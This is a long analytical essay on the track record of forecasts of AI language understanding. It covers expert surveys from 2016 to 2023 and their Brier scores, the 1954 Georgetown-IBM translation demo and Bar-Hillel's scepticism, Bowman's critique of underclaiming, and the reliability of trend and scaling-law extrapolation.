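Zhang and colleagues ran the first follow-up survey, mostly in the autumn of 2019, and used forecasts from 296 researchers. They changed the criterion from "feasible" to "achieved and made public", so that people could later agree on whether a task had been achieved. They also replaced the school essay with a ten-page college essay and dropped the three question-answering tasks. In the fixed-probabilities version, which only 17 to 26 people answered for each task, the median time to a 50% chance was 5 years for translation, 8 for telephone banking, 10 for the college essay and 15 for the novel.

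The forecast for when AI could write a bestselling novel changed the most. When Zhang and colleagues combined both versions of the question and analysed the two surveys in the same way, the date by which researchers gave this a 50% chance moved from 2059 to 2034, even though the 2019 wording was stricter and required a novel that actually reaches the bestseller list. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent progress in language models such as BERT may have changed researchers' minds.

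AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey in the summer of 2022 with the original wording. About 740 researchers took part, including 45 who had also answered in 2016. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the survey closed. The table shows the median forecast of when each task would have a 50% chance of being achieved. The 2016 and 2019 figures are from the fixed-probabilities answers, and the 2022 figures are from Alexander.

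| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2019 | Forecast in 2022 | Verdict of the two 2023 gradings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2023 | 2024 | 2027 | Not met |
| Telephone banking | 2022 | 2027 | 2027 | Not met |
| Factoid questions | 2021 | Not included | 2026–27 | Met |
| Open-ended questions | 2026 | Not included | 2027 | Met |
| Questions without settled answers | 2026 | Not included | 2032 | Met |
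| School essay | 2023 | 2029 (college essay) | 2025 | Disputed |
| Bestselling novel | 2046 | 2034 | 2032 | Not met |

Alexander reports that judges found that ChatGPT had achieved five of the survey's tasks, including all three question-answering tasks. The researchers had forecast that those five were between four and ten years away. The median forecast for answering questions without settled answers was ten years, the same as in 2016.

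Some of the 2022 forecasts gave future dates for tasks that machines could already do. Researchers predicted that machines would play world-class poker in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had beaten top players in 2019. They predicted that machines would write simple sorting programs in Python in 2025, but Alexander judged that machines could do this by 2021. He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 researchers expected machines to master tasks and the actual order.

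He suspects that many researchers answered five or ten years because that sounds right for a moderately hard problem in any year, rather than estimating a date. If people always gave the same interval, the forecast date would move six years later between surveys held six years apart, whereas a forecast of a fixed date wouldn't move unless they learned something new. The date for the median task moved three years later, halfway between the two. Among the language tasks, the date moved later by one year for open-ended questions, two for the essay, four for translation, five for telephone banking, five and a half for factoid questions and six for questions without settled answers. Only the date for the novel moved earlier, by 14 years.

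On this account, the 2016 researchers looked prescient about the essay partly because the interval they usually forecast happened to end in the right year. Researchers in 2022 forecast similar intervals, but their predictions looked badly wrong.

The 2022 researchers who expected the factoid task to take until 2027 may have had a stricter standard than Alexander's judges. The task requires a machine to find answers on the internet and to do better than an expert who is also online. The original ChatGPT answered from what it had learned in training, without searching the web, and sometimes invented facts. The forecasts for poker and sorting programs are harder to defend this way, since systems had already done both in public.

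The capability may also have existed before ChatGPT made it obvious. In June 2022, Zhang and colleagues wrote that answering factoid questions and writing a school essay might already be feasible, but that they knew of nobody who had tested recent language models on those tasks. If the tasks were already feasible, the researchers had missed an advance in their own field, and it came before ChatGPT let many people try the technology.

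By the autumn of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, researchers had moved their dates earlier. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and got about 250 estimates for each task. Across the 32 original tasks, the 50% date was on average one year earlier than in the 2022 survey. It moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. The revision was modest, but it reversed the previous tendency for dates to move later.

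In 2016, researchers' combined forecast was that AI would be able to write a bestselling novel in 33 years. By 2023, researchers expected this within ten years. The few tasks they expected to take longer included proving publishable mathematical theorems and wiring a new house.

The two ways of asking also continued to give different answers in 2023. On a separate question about general AI, the fixed-years version put the 50% date 34 years away, while the fixed-probabilities version put it 17 years away. Surveying eight times as many people as in 2016 made the averages more precise but didn't show which version to believe.

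### Grading the language tasks in mid-2026

The verdicts below are judgements based on the wording of each task and the general abilities of leading language models in mid-2026, not on a formal test of each task. A strict grader could reasonably reject some of them.

The translation milestone has probably been met. It requires a machine to translate only as well as a bilingual amateur, a much lower standard than a professional's, and only for most kinds of text and most popular languages. Leading models translate letters, news and instructions fluently between widely used languages. They may still make mistakes in poetry, legal drafting or very long documents, but an amateur would too.

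The task of answering questions without settled answers is the easiest to call met, because it requires only good answers. The task for open-ended questions is also met on a plain reading, since models can now search the web and explain what they find. The one for factoid questions is probably met too, but its wording is awkward, because a subject expert with internet access will rarely fail to find out how many species of lizard live in Great Britain. That leaves a machine little room to be more accurate, though it can more easily be faster or do equally well across a far wider range of subjects.

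The essay milestone has been met if "plagiarism detector" means software that looks for copied passages, as it generally did in 2016. Models can write well enough to get high marks in a high-school history class, and a newly generated essay need not copy anything. The answer is less clear if the term also covers newer programs that try to recognise machine writing, because their results vary and students can revise the text.

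It remains uncertain whether machines can do telephone banking. They can hold a fluent spoken conversation, but the task also includes handling unusual requests and not annoying customers more than a person would. Only a direct comparison with human operators would settle the question. Banks' reluctance to adopt such a system shouldn't count as a failure, because the survey was about what was feasible.

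The novel milestone is uncertain for a different reason. A book's place on a best-seller list depends on publicity and the author's fame as well as its quality, so there is no clear test of whether a novel is "good enough". It therefore seems safer to treat the milestone as unmet.

If translation, the three question-answering tasks and the essay all count as met, the fixed-years probabilities for those five tasks have a Brier score of 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The calculation is (0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.6² + 0.75²)/5.

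But scoring only the tasks that came true is unfair, because a higher probability always scores better on events that happened, and a forecaster who had called everything certain would get a perfect score. The next table therefore includes the two uncertain tasks, with scores for each possible pair of verdicts. The fixed-probabilities column again assumes that probability rises in a straight line between the dates that researchers gave. This makes the ten-year chance 65% for translation and the essay, 90% for telephone banking and factoid questions, 50% for the other two kinds of question and 10% for the novel.

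| Tasks counted | Brier score, fixed-years answers | Brier score, fixed-probabilities answers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the five judged met | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| All seven; telephone banking and novel unmet | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| All seven; only the novel unmet | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| All seven; only telephone banking unmet | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| All seven met | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The fixed-years answers score worse than 0.25 in every row, though only slightly if telephone banking and the novel both count as unmet. So on these verdicts, that group was too cautious about language. The fixed-probabilities answers score better than 0.25 in every row but one.

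If the essay task is judged unmet because software can detect machine writing, the fixed-years score for the original five tasks falls from 0.33 to 0.23. The disputed meaning of "plagiarism detectors" can therefore determine whether these researchers did better or worse than someone who always said 50%.

### How much can seven related tasks show?

If a single person had given the fixed-years answers, that person would have expected about 2.6 of the seven language tasks to be feasible by mid-2026. At least five probably were. If the tasks were independent, the chance of five or more under these forecasts would be only about 5%, so the result would be fairly strong evidence that the forecasts were too low.

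The tasks weren't independent, because general-purpose language models brought most of the advances. If a single underlying trend determined all the outcomes, tasks would become feasible in order of the probability that researchers gave them. The chance of five or more becoming feasible would then be 40%, the probability given to the fifth most likely task. A result that would be surprising if the tasks were independent would therefore be quite ordinary.

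Another way to see the problem is to estimate how many independent results the seven tasks are worth. A standard approximation is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of tasks and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their outcomes. With seven tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is 1.75. Nobody knows the true correlation, but at that level the seven verdicts carry less information than two unrelated forecasts would. They can rule out the idea that researchers had wildly exaggerated hopes for language in 2016. They can't establish that machine-learning researchers are habitually too cautious, or that they would be so about the next ten years.

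The fixed-probabilities version generally produced earlier dates, so it did well on tasks where progress was fast, but the scores don't prove that it is the better way to ask. For folding laundry, it gave a 90% chance within ten years, while the fixed-years version gave 55%. If language had advanced as slowly as robotics had by 2023, the fixed-years answers would have scored better.

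## Have forecasts of language understanding been too early or too late?

The best-known forecasts of the 1950s were decades too early, while many made since 2015 have been too late. The sceptics who disputed the 1950s forecasts were right for about half a century, though some of their reasons later proved wrong.

### Five years, perhaps three

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. Most of the 60 or so sentences, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical method from potatoes", came from organic chemistry. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a system with just six rules and 250 dictionary entries for word stems and endings.

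The machine used some of the rules to choose between two meanings. The Russian stem "ugl-", for example, can mean "coal" or "angle". A code on the stem made the machine check the code on the next entry. In one sentence, that entry was the ending "-a", and its code made the machine print "angle". The linguists had assigned every code by hand, and no entry had more than two English equivalents.

Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" machine translation in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact". Cuthbert Hurd of IBM expected to have a purpose-built translating machine within three to five years, according to a press report reprinted in Hutchins (1994). Another newspaper reported that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. That is 200 words per rule, about five times the 42 or so entries that each rule served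 in the demonstration. Each rule was more likely to cover fewer words as the vocabulary grew, since a larger vocabulary has more words with several meanings.

Dostert's five years passed without the promised result. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel wrote that nobody had even begun to plan a translation centre where computers did part of the work. In their July 2015 *Science* review, *Advances in natural language processing*, Hirschberg and Manning say the hand-built systems of the early decades had very limited success. Progress came in the 1990s and 2000s, when researchers calculated statistics from large collections of translated text. Even in 2015, the free online services were "only just serviceable" for getting the gist of a passage. If Dostert meant translation of that quality, he was too early by roughly half a century.

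He had been more careful than his reputation suggests. He said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. He also said "may well be" without giving a probability, and referred to "important areas" without specifying how good the translations would be. Neil Macdonald, a commentator at the time, compared the demonstration to the Wright brothers' first flight and warned that a vast amount of work remained.

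### The box in the pen

In 1954, Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that Bar-Hillel had given up hope of machines producing acceptable translations of literature and was aiming instead at technical prose. Bar-Hillel (1960) went further in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, arguing that machines working without human help would not match a qualified translator in the foreseeable future.

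His argument starts with a short story about a boy who loses his toy box and is happy to find it. The crucial sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and many languages have different words for the two. Readers choose the enclosure because they know roughly how big toy boxes and pens are. The text doesn't contain that knowledge, so a program could read the whole paragraph, or a whole book, and still lack the information to choose the right meaning.

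Bar-Hillel's colleagues asked why they couldn't give the machine this knowledge. He replied that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know an unlimited number of facts, because they can infer new ones whenever they need them. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. A machine might make such inferences, but nobody had seriously proposed a way to have it make them when a person would.

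He admitted that he didn't know how often sentences like this occurred, and that a whole article might contain none. But if they occurred at all, somebody would have to check the output. He also warned against judging progress by the share of the work already done. A program might narrow the possible English versions of a 20-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about 80, but 80 versions can mean four words with three possible translations each (3⁴ = 81), and those are probably the hardest words in the sentence.

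Bar-Hillel was right that no program at the time could reliably interpret the sentence about the pen. His forecast that machines would not produce translations of human quality in "the foreseeable future" had no date, but it held for at least 55 years, since Hirschberg and Manning judged in 2015 that machines still could not do so. He was wrong that no "imaginable" program could choose the right meaning of "pen". Current language models do so easily, although the sentence is famous enough that their training data probably includes explanations of it.

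Less famous sentences give better evidence. The Winograd Schema test asks what a pronoun refers to when the answer depends on everyday knowledge, as in "The piano would not go into the van because it was too small". *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) reports that BERT scored slightly below chance on one version of this test, while DeBERTa, from 2020, scored 96%. Shortcuts like those in entailment tests may explain part of the gain. Still, models had evidently learned from text a good deal of the knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought nobody could supply, without anyone writing an encyclopedia for them.

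Bar-Hillel's conclusion has held up better than his argument. He required the quality of a qualified translator, and it is still debatable whether machines reach that for every kind of document. It is harder to defend the stronger claim he made soon afterwards, that fully automatic translation would "never approach" that quality, even for scientific and technical texts (Bar-Hillel, 1962).

Bar-Hillel, the leading sceptic, wrote in a heading of *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) that commercial, partly mechanised translation of high quality was "attainable in the near future". In 2015 Hirschberg and Manning were still suggesting that researchers rethink translation as a job for people and computers together. Bar-Hillel's forecast for partly mechanised translation, the method he preferred, may therefore have been too early.

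In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, reported that a decade of research had failed to meet expectations and saw no prospect of useful machine translation soon. Funding fell sharply afterwards. The committee's forecast was accurate for many years, but it also helped cause the slow progress it predicted, so it is hard to judge how good a forecast it was.

### Caution before the breakthrough

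By 2015 the optimists had become more careful. Hirschberg and Manning were confident that more data, more computing power and better machine learning would bring substantial progress in the short term. But they expected that the "truly difficult problems" of meaning, context and knowledge would "probably require new discoveries in linguistics and inference".

The first forecast was right. The second looks mostly wrong, because progress on those problems came largely from new network designs and much larger models, and owed little to linguistics. A defender could call the new designs discoveries about inference, broadly defined as how a machine reaches a conclusion, and the forecast has no resolution criteria to settle the point. Hirschberg and Manning also described translation by neural networks, then about a year old, as extremely promising. That approach would matter most, but they didn't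 expect it to handle the difficult problems.

Schubert was more pessimistic in *What Kinds of Knowledge are Needed for Genuine Understanding?*, written around 2015. He judged that broad understanding and common-sense reasoning remained "well out of reach". His test case was to explain why a man called Randy, who learns that his cancer is terminal, stops chemotherapy and enters a hospice programme. Schubert listed eleven pieces of knowledge that seemed essential to the answer, including that chemotherapy causes suffering and that people who learn something then know it. He did not think any technique then available, including deep learning, could "begin to crack it".

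He had two reasons. First, a machine would need tens of millions of such pieces of knowledge, perhaps hundreds of millions, in a form it could combine freely. Second, machine learning could produce only the kinds of output that people had given it examples of. It could learn to translate from sentences that people had labelled with translations, but it could not invent a suitable way to represent knowledge.

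Schubert was probably right about the systems of 2015. But language models in 2026 readily explain Randy's decision, and can also explain what changes if he only dreamed that his cancer was terminal. Developers trained these models mainly to predict the next word in ordinary text, which needs no labels, so the limit on labelled examples mattered much less than Schubert thought. He defined genuine understanding as the kind that lets a system reason with what it reads and already knows. A forecaster can test for that, though Schubert might answer that a fluent explanation isn't genuine understanding. The remaining dispute is about how reliably models reason this way.

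Zhou, Duan and colleagues at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing were more hopeful. In *The Next 10 Years Look Golden for Natural Language Processing Research*, they predicted that people would use machines as interpreters at meetings, and that computers would write many news articles, find flaws in contracts, and turn a hiker's photo and thoughts into a poem. The page is undated but mentions November 2018, so its ten years run until at least late 2028.

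With about two years left, general-purpose models can already write the articles and the poem, and can point out many flaws in a contract. The predictions about what people will do are harder to grade, because "many" articles could mean 5% or 50%. The article was less accurate about methods than about uses, as Lenat's guesses about Cyc had been. Its ideal system would first work out the grammar of each sentence and draw on a large, purpose-built store of common sense. It raised in passing the question of whether larger models and more text would bring further gains.

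Three of the same researchers were more guarded in a journal paper, *Progress in Neural NLP* (Zhou, Duan and colleagues, 2020). They wrote that neural networks still did poorly where labelled data were scarce and that researchers had yet to deal with reasoning properly. They also gave the example "The mouse is on the table", from which a program can't tell whether to use the Chinese word for the animal or the one for the computer device. Bar-Hillel had treated his similar sentence about a pen as evidence that the goal was out of reach, but sixty years later Zhou and colleagues treated theirs as a reason to build models that read the rest of the document.

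### Forecasts that came with numbers

Grading these outlooks takes a lot of interpretation because none of them gives a probability. Forecasts from more recent contests are easier to grade. In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt launched a contest with cash prizes, in which forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. The two relevant here are MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and MATH, which has problems from school mathematics competitions.

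For June 2022, the forecasters' combined prediction was about 57% on MMLU and 13% on MATH, but the actual scores were about 68% and 50%. They had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, so within the first year their forecast for that test proved three years too late. They were too optimistic about image-recognition systems, which became resistant to doctored pictures more slowly than they predicted.

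In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists gave an AI system about a 9% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, gave it about 2%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported scores at the gold-medal level. On that question, the Brier score is 0.83 for a 9% forecast and 0.96 for a 2% forecast, where 1 is the worst possible.

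Both contests suggest that forecasters were too cautious, but their evidence is far from independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models caused all three misses. Two of the three also concern mathematics, where progress may have been faster than in linking or structuring because a program can often check the answers.

Another survey from 2022, the NLP Community Metasurvey, asked language researchers for their opinions and for their guesses about their colleagues' opinions. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents guessed that 47% would. Nobody can score these opinions as forecasts because they don't include dates, but they show that researchers greatly overestimated their field's optimism about scaling.

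### Can experts tell which ideas will work?

A forecaster who expects a particular method to produce an advance needs some ability to judge methods before anyone has tested them. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two ways of getting a model to break its safety rules, removed the results, and asked which idea had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

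Twenty-five language researchers, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs in all. About two thirds had published on their topic. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. Majority votes within each group were right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), while tossing a coin would be right half the time.

With only 45 pairs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be above 60%. Counting only the best researcher on each topic gave 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues chose those people by their scores on the same pairs, which inflates the result. A version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on 6,000 earlier pairs got 64.4%, or seven more pairs right than the majority vote. It scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, while leading models without this training did no better than guessing.

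The researchers also agreed with one another less than it seems. On average, a researcher's answer matched the majority vote 75% of the time. But each person's answer is part of the vote, so even five people tossing coins would match their own majority about 69% of the time.

These were short-term judgements between two specific ideas, so they give little direct evidence about ten-year forecasts. A field can also advance predictably even when nobody knows which of its ideas will succeed. If 20 independent ideas each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). The study gives better reason to doubt forecasts that depend on one favoured method, or that dismiss an advance because no current method looks promising.

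### Why the forecasts went wrong

Incentives explain some of the optimism. Dostert believed that a practical demonstration was needed to prove machine translation could work, and Bar-Hillel complained that researchers had misled themselves and their funding agencies by promising a complete solution. The two articles by Microsoft's researchers also fit this explanation. The one on the company's website predicted a golden decade, while the one in a journal discussed unsolved problems. But the articles' different purposes may also explain the contrast, and the hopeful one has proved more accurate.

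Sceptics can also have a stake in their forecasts. Schubert had worked for decades on EPILOG, a system that reasons with explicit, logic-like statements, and he described it as a rocket engine waiting for fuel. He argued that machine learning could not represent knowledge properly, which would mean that systems like his were needed. He may still be right, but a forecaster should discount his argument as they would a company's promises. Such interests don't explain the errors in the 2021 contest, where forecasters could win money for accuracy and still predicted far too low a score on the MATH benchmark.

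A better explanation is that people on both sides judged the future by the methods they knew. In 1954 the optimists thought that writing more rules like the first six would be enough. Bar-Hillel saw that it wouldn't be, but he assumed that somebody would have to put the facts into the machine. Schubert assumed that people would have to label the examples. This habit made forecasts too early when the current method was about to stall and too late when a better one was about to replace it. It is hard to correct for because a forecaster can't know which is about to happen.

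The pen and Randy's illness also show that a hard case can be mistaken for an impossible one. A sentence that every current program gets wrong is good evidence about current programs, but showing that future programs will also fail requires an argument that no method could supply what is missing. Bar-Hillel tried to make that argument, but it depended on dismissing the encyclopedia, which he did in a single paragraph. Hard cases are still useful for estimating reliability. He was right that rare errors matter if nobody checks the output, and such errors could keep councils from using machine-made argument maps even after the average map has become good.

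Later retellings can make a forecast sound bolder than it was. Dostert made a hedged forecast about important areas of several languages, but the website History of Information presents it as a claim by some participants that translation would be "a solved problem" within three to five years. The distortion began almost at once, since reporters in 1954 mostly quoted the 20 or so sentences on general subjects and paid less attention to the repetitive ones about chemistry. People also remember bold failures, which make good stories, more than cautious forecasts that came true or advances that nobody predicted. A list of famous mistakes therefore can't show how often researchers are too optimistic. Measuring that requires forecasts recorded before the results were known, such as those in the 2016 survey, and the recorded forecasts for language tend to be cautious.

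### The harm in understating progress

Bowman argues that language researchers have reacted to hype by making the opposite mistake, which he calls underclaiming. He agrees that hype exists, and one of his examples is a 2018 claim that a Microsoft system translated Chinese news as well as people did, which he says severely overstated the achievement. But he thinks that false claims about what machines can't do also cause harm, and that reviewers rarely challenge them.

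People most often understate progress by citing an old model's failure as if it applied to new ones. In 2017 Jia and Liang added misleading sentences to the passages in a reading test. The best system they studied scored 81 on the original test, but only 39 and 50 on two altered versions. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 and 77 on the altered versions, cutting the errors by about half. Later papers still cited the 2017 result as evidence about current systems in general.

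Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT. The analysis typically came nearly three years after the model's release. Anyone who reviews such work will compare the successes of the latest models with the failures of older ones, as Lappin did with entailment in 2026.

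This delay means that a ten-year forecast starts from out-of-date results. Suppose error rates halve every two years. A forecaster who treats three-year-old results as current will think that systems make about 2.8 times as many errors as they do (2^1.5). Even if the forecaster gets the trend right, every date in the forecast will be three years too late.

Some researchers may stress the limits of these systems to discourage harmful uses. Bowman thinks this can backfire. An employer who sees that a program sorts job applications effectively has little reason to trust researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warning that it is biased. Understating progress also leaves governments and researchers less prepared for more capable systems, whose effects, good and bad, are likely to be larger.

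His evidence consists of examples and small samples, so it doesn't show how common underclaiming is or whether it outweighs hype. His remedy is useful either way, which is that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether somebody designed the test to trick it. Bar-Hillel's pen, Schubert's patient and Jia and Liang's altered passages were sound evidence about the systems of their day, and became misleading only when people later repeated them without the date.

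## How far ahead can trends be extrapolated?

A forecaster who extends a measured trend has to judge only whether scores will keep rising as before, not which research idea will succeed. *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues) describes trend extrapolation as probably the most widely used statistical forecasting technique. Its best example comes from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. The line reached the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, the year a program beat him.

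The chess forecast had unusual advantages. It used about 30 years of data to look two years ahead, chess ratings have no upper limit, and everyone agreed on what beating Kasparov would mean. A forecaster of language understanding usually wants to look ten years ahead using a few years of scores on a test with a maximum of 100%.

### Fitting a curve to a score

If the best score on an entailment test rises from 60% to 80% in two years, a straight line through those points reaches 100% two years later and an impossible 110% the year after that. Forecasters therefore usually fit an S-shaped logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens as it nears the top.

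To fit one, they convert each score s into its logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

They then fit a straight line to the logits,

logit(score) = a + bt

where t is the time in years, a is the logit at the start and b is the yearly rise.

In the example, 60% has a logit of 0.41 and 80% has a logit of 1.39, so b is about 0.49 a year. The logit of 95% is 2.94, which is 1.56 higher than that of 80%, so a score of 95% should come about 3.2 years after the 80% score (1.56/0.49). A score of 99% should come about 6.5 years after the 80% score. Extrapolating this curve means assuming that the ratio of right to wrong answers grows by about 63% every year. That ratio is 4 to 1 at a score of 80% and 19 to 1 at 95%.

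If a tenth of the test's official labels are wrong, a system that always answers correctly scores 90%, and the right curve is 0.9 times a logistic curve. This curve can also pass exactly through 60% and 80%, but it reaches only 89% after 3.2 years and never reaches 95%. One year after the 80% result, the first curve gives 87% and the second gives 85%, a difference that a test with 1,000 items could barely detect. The early scores fit both curves, so a forecaster has to check the labels to find the ceiling.

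Small errors in the scores also change the forecast. If the true scores were 59% and 81%, the curve would reach 95% in 2.8 years, and if they were 61% and 79%, it would take 3.7 years. Such errors have a larger effect at the bottom of the curve. A system that answers 3 of 300 questions correctly one year and 6 the next would be expected to reach 50% about five and a half years later. If it had answered 9 correctly in the second year, it would take about three years, so three lucky guesses could move the date by more than two years.

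### From computing power to a task score

Some forecasters extrapolate from a cause of progress rather than from the passage of time, usually the computing power developers use to train a model. They forecast how much computing power developers will use, estimate how well a model trained with that much will predict text, and convert that estimate into a score on the task.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the computing power used to train leading models has grown between fourfold and sixfold a year since 2010. Ten more years of growth would multiply it by about a million at the lower rate and about 60 million at the higher rate. Either increase would require enormous amounts of money, chips and electricity, so even this relatively regular trend is hard to extend to 2036.

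The second step uses a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's size and training data to its loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) use a well-known version that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Researchers estimate the other constants from models they have already trained. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. Developers can fit the formula to small models and predict the loss of a much larger one quite accurately before they train it.

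The final step, from loss to a task score, is the least reliable. Suppose a question about Anna's letter has two possible answers, "Mill Street" (right) and "Bridge Street" (wrong). A small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the wrong one 1%, with the rest spread over everything else it could have written, so it picks "Mill Street". A larger model gives them 6% and 7%. The probability of the right answer has tripled, as a scaling law might predict, but the model now picks the wrong answer and its score on the question falls from 1 to 0.

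In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely performance follows computing power in five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They first measured the probability each model assigned to the right answer, out of everything it could have written. On a benchmark of school science questions, this probability rose predictably with computing power (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. The share fell to 40% when they counted only the probabilities of the listed answers, and it fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster would also have to predict how much probability the model assigns to each wrong option.

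*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found that task scores closely followed a simple scaling trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. On some tasks, scores fall as models get larger, or fall and then rise.

According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), however, a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that loss does correspond to ability across models of different sizes and designs, provided that the training data stay the same. A laboratory planning its next model can reasonably assume that they will, but developers will change their training data over ten years.

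Average scores across many tasks are also easier to predict than scores on single tasks, which is a problem for anyone who wants to forecast one ability, such as linking. David Owen's 2024 study, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, related computing power to scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. According to Pimpale and colleagues, he could predict the combined score but not the scores on individual tasks.

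### How accurate were such forecasts?

Researchers can back-test a forecasting method by fitting it to results up to some date and comparing its predictions with later results. Pimpale and colleagues back-tested six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. Two of the methods predicted a benchmark score directly from release date or computing power. The other four first predicted a measure of general ability, then converted it to a score with a logistic curve. This measure was either a rating from the website Chatbot Arena, based on people's votes between pairs of answers, or a single factor that summarised a model's scores on several benchmarks.

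The table gives the root mean square error for the leading models, in percentage points. This measure of typical error counts large misses more heavily than small ones.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Factor from several benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Even the best method was typically off by about 8 points, and some of the test periods were only two months long. The ranking of the methods is also uncertain, since very few of the 38 models were among the leaders when they came out. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about how well the methods would work over longer periods.

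They then forecast future scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that require fixing bugs in existing software. They predicted that by January 2026 a model with simple tools would solve 54% of the problems and the best systems would solve 87%. The tools make a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% with simple tools, whereas the best public system using the same model solved 62%.

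The 87% forecast was about 6 points too high, a respectable error for a forecast made nearly a year ahead. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, close to the best published result at the turn of the year. The 54% forecast is harder to grade because it depends on the particular tools Pimpale and colleagues gave the models.

Their logistic curve assumed that a perfect system would score 100%, which was probably a mistake. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed, and announced in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct repairs. That is about 82 of the 500 problems, so a system that repaired every fault correctly might score only about 84%. A system could score higher if it passed faulty tests by luck or because it had seen the original repairs in training. Still, the audit shows that an overlooked limit on scores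 can make a forecast unreliable after only a year.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tried to predict the best benchmark scores that developers could achieve with a given amount of computing power. They collected results for thousands of freely available models and fitted a logistic curve that about 98% of the models should fall on or below. They divided the models into four periods, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models on or below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%.

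The exceptions were mostly in mathematics, where new models kept exceeding the curve. In a separate analysis, the best score expected from a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on hard mathematics problems between the earliest and latest models in the data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a test of academic knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Model size was the same, so these gains came from better training methods, and a forecast based only on size would have missed them.

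The stable results are also less impressive than they appear, because most of the periods lasted three months, and Zhang, Jin and colleagues deliberately tested the curve only on models within the range of computing power that it already covered. Their study therefore supports using logistic curves to estimate what is achievable now, but is weak evidence about models a million times larger. Predictions within a single training run are similarly limited, because the later stages they predict can be only weeks away. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), a logistic curve predicted later performance on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, with a typical error of about 2 points, while a curve based on loss was off by about 8.

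### Formulas against experts

A formula can be useful without being very accurate if the alternative is an expert's guess. Xia, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks*. Their program, NLPERF, predicts the result of a language experiment from facts such as the languages involved, the amount of training data and how many words two text collections share. They also asked ten translation researchers, each with at least three papers at leading conferences, to predict how well a system would translate talks from various languages into English.

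The scores were in BLEU, the word-matching measure, which typically ranges from 1 to 40 in translation. Predicting the average score every time gave a typical error of 12.6 points. The experts' error was 9.4 points when they knew only the languages and facts about the data, and 7.3 points when they could also see the results of other experiments. NLPERF's error was 6.0 points, and only one of the ten experts did about as well.

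The advantage was smaller on entity linking across languages. NLPERF's typical error was 7.8 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for averaging earlier results in the same language.

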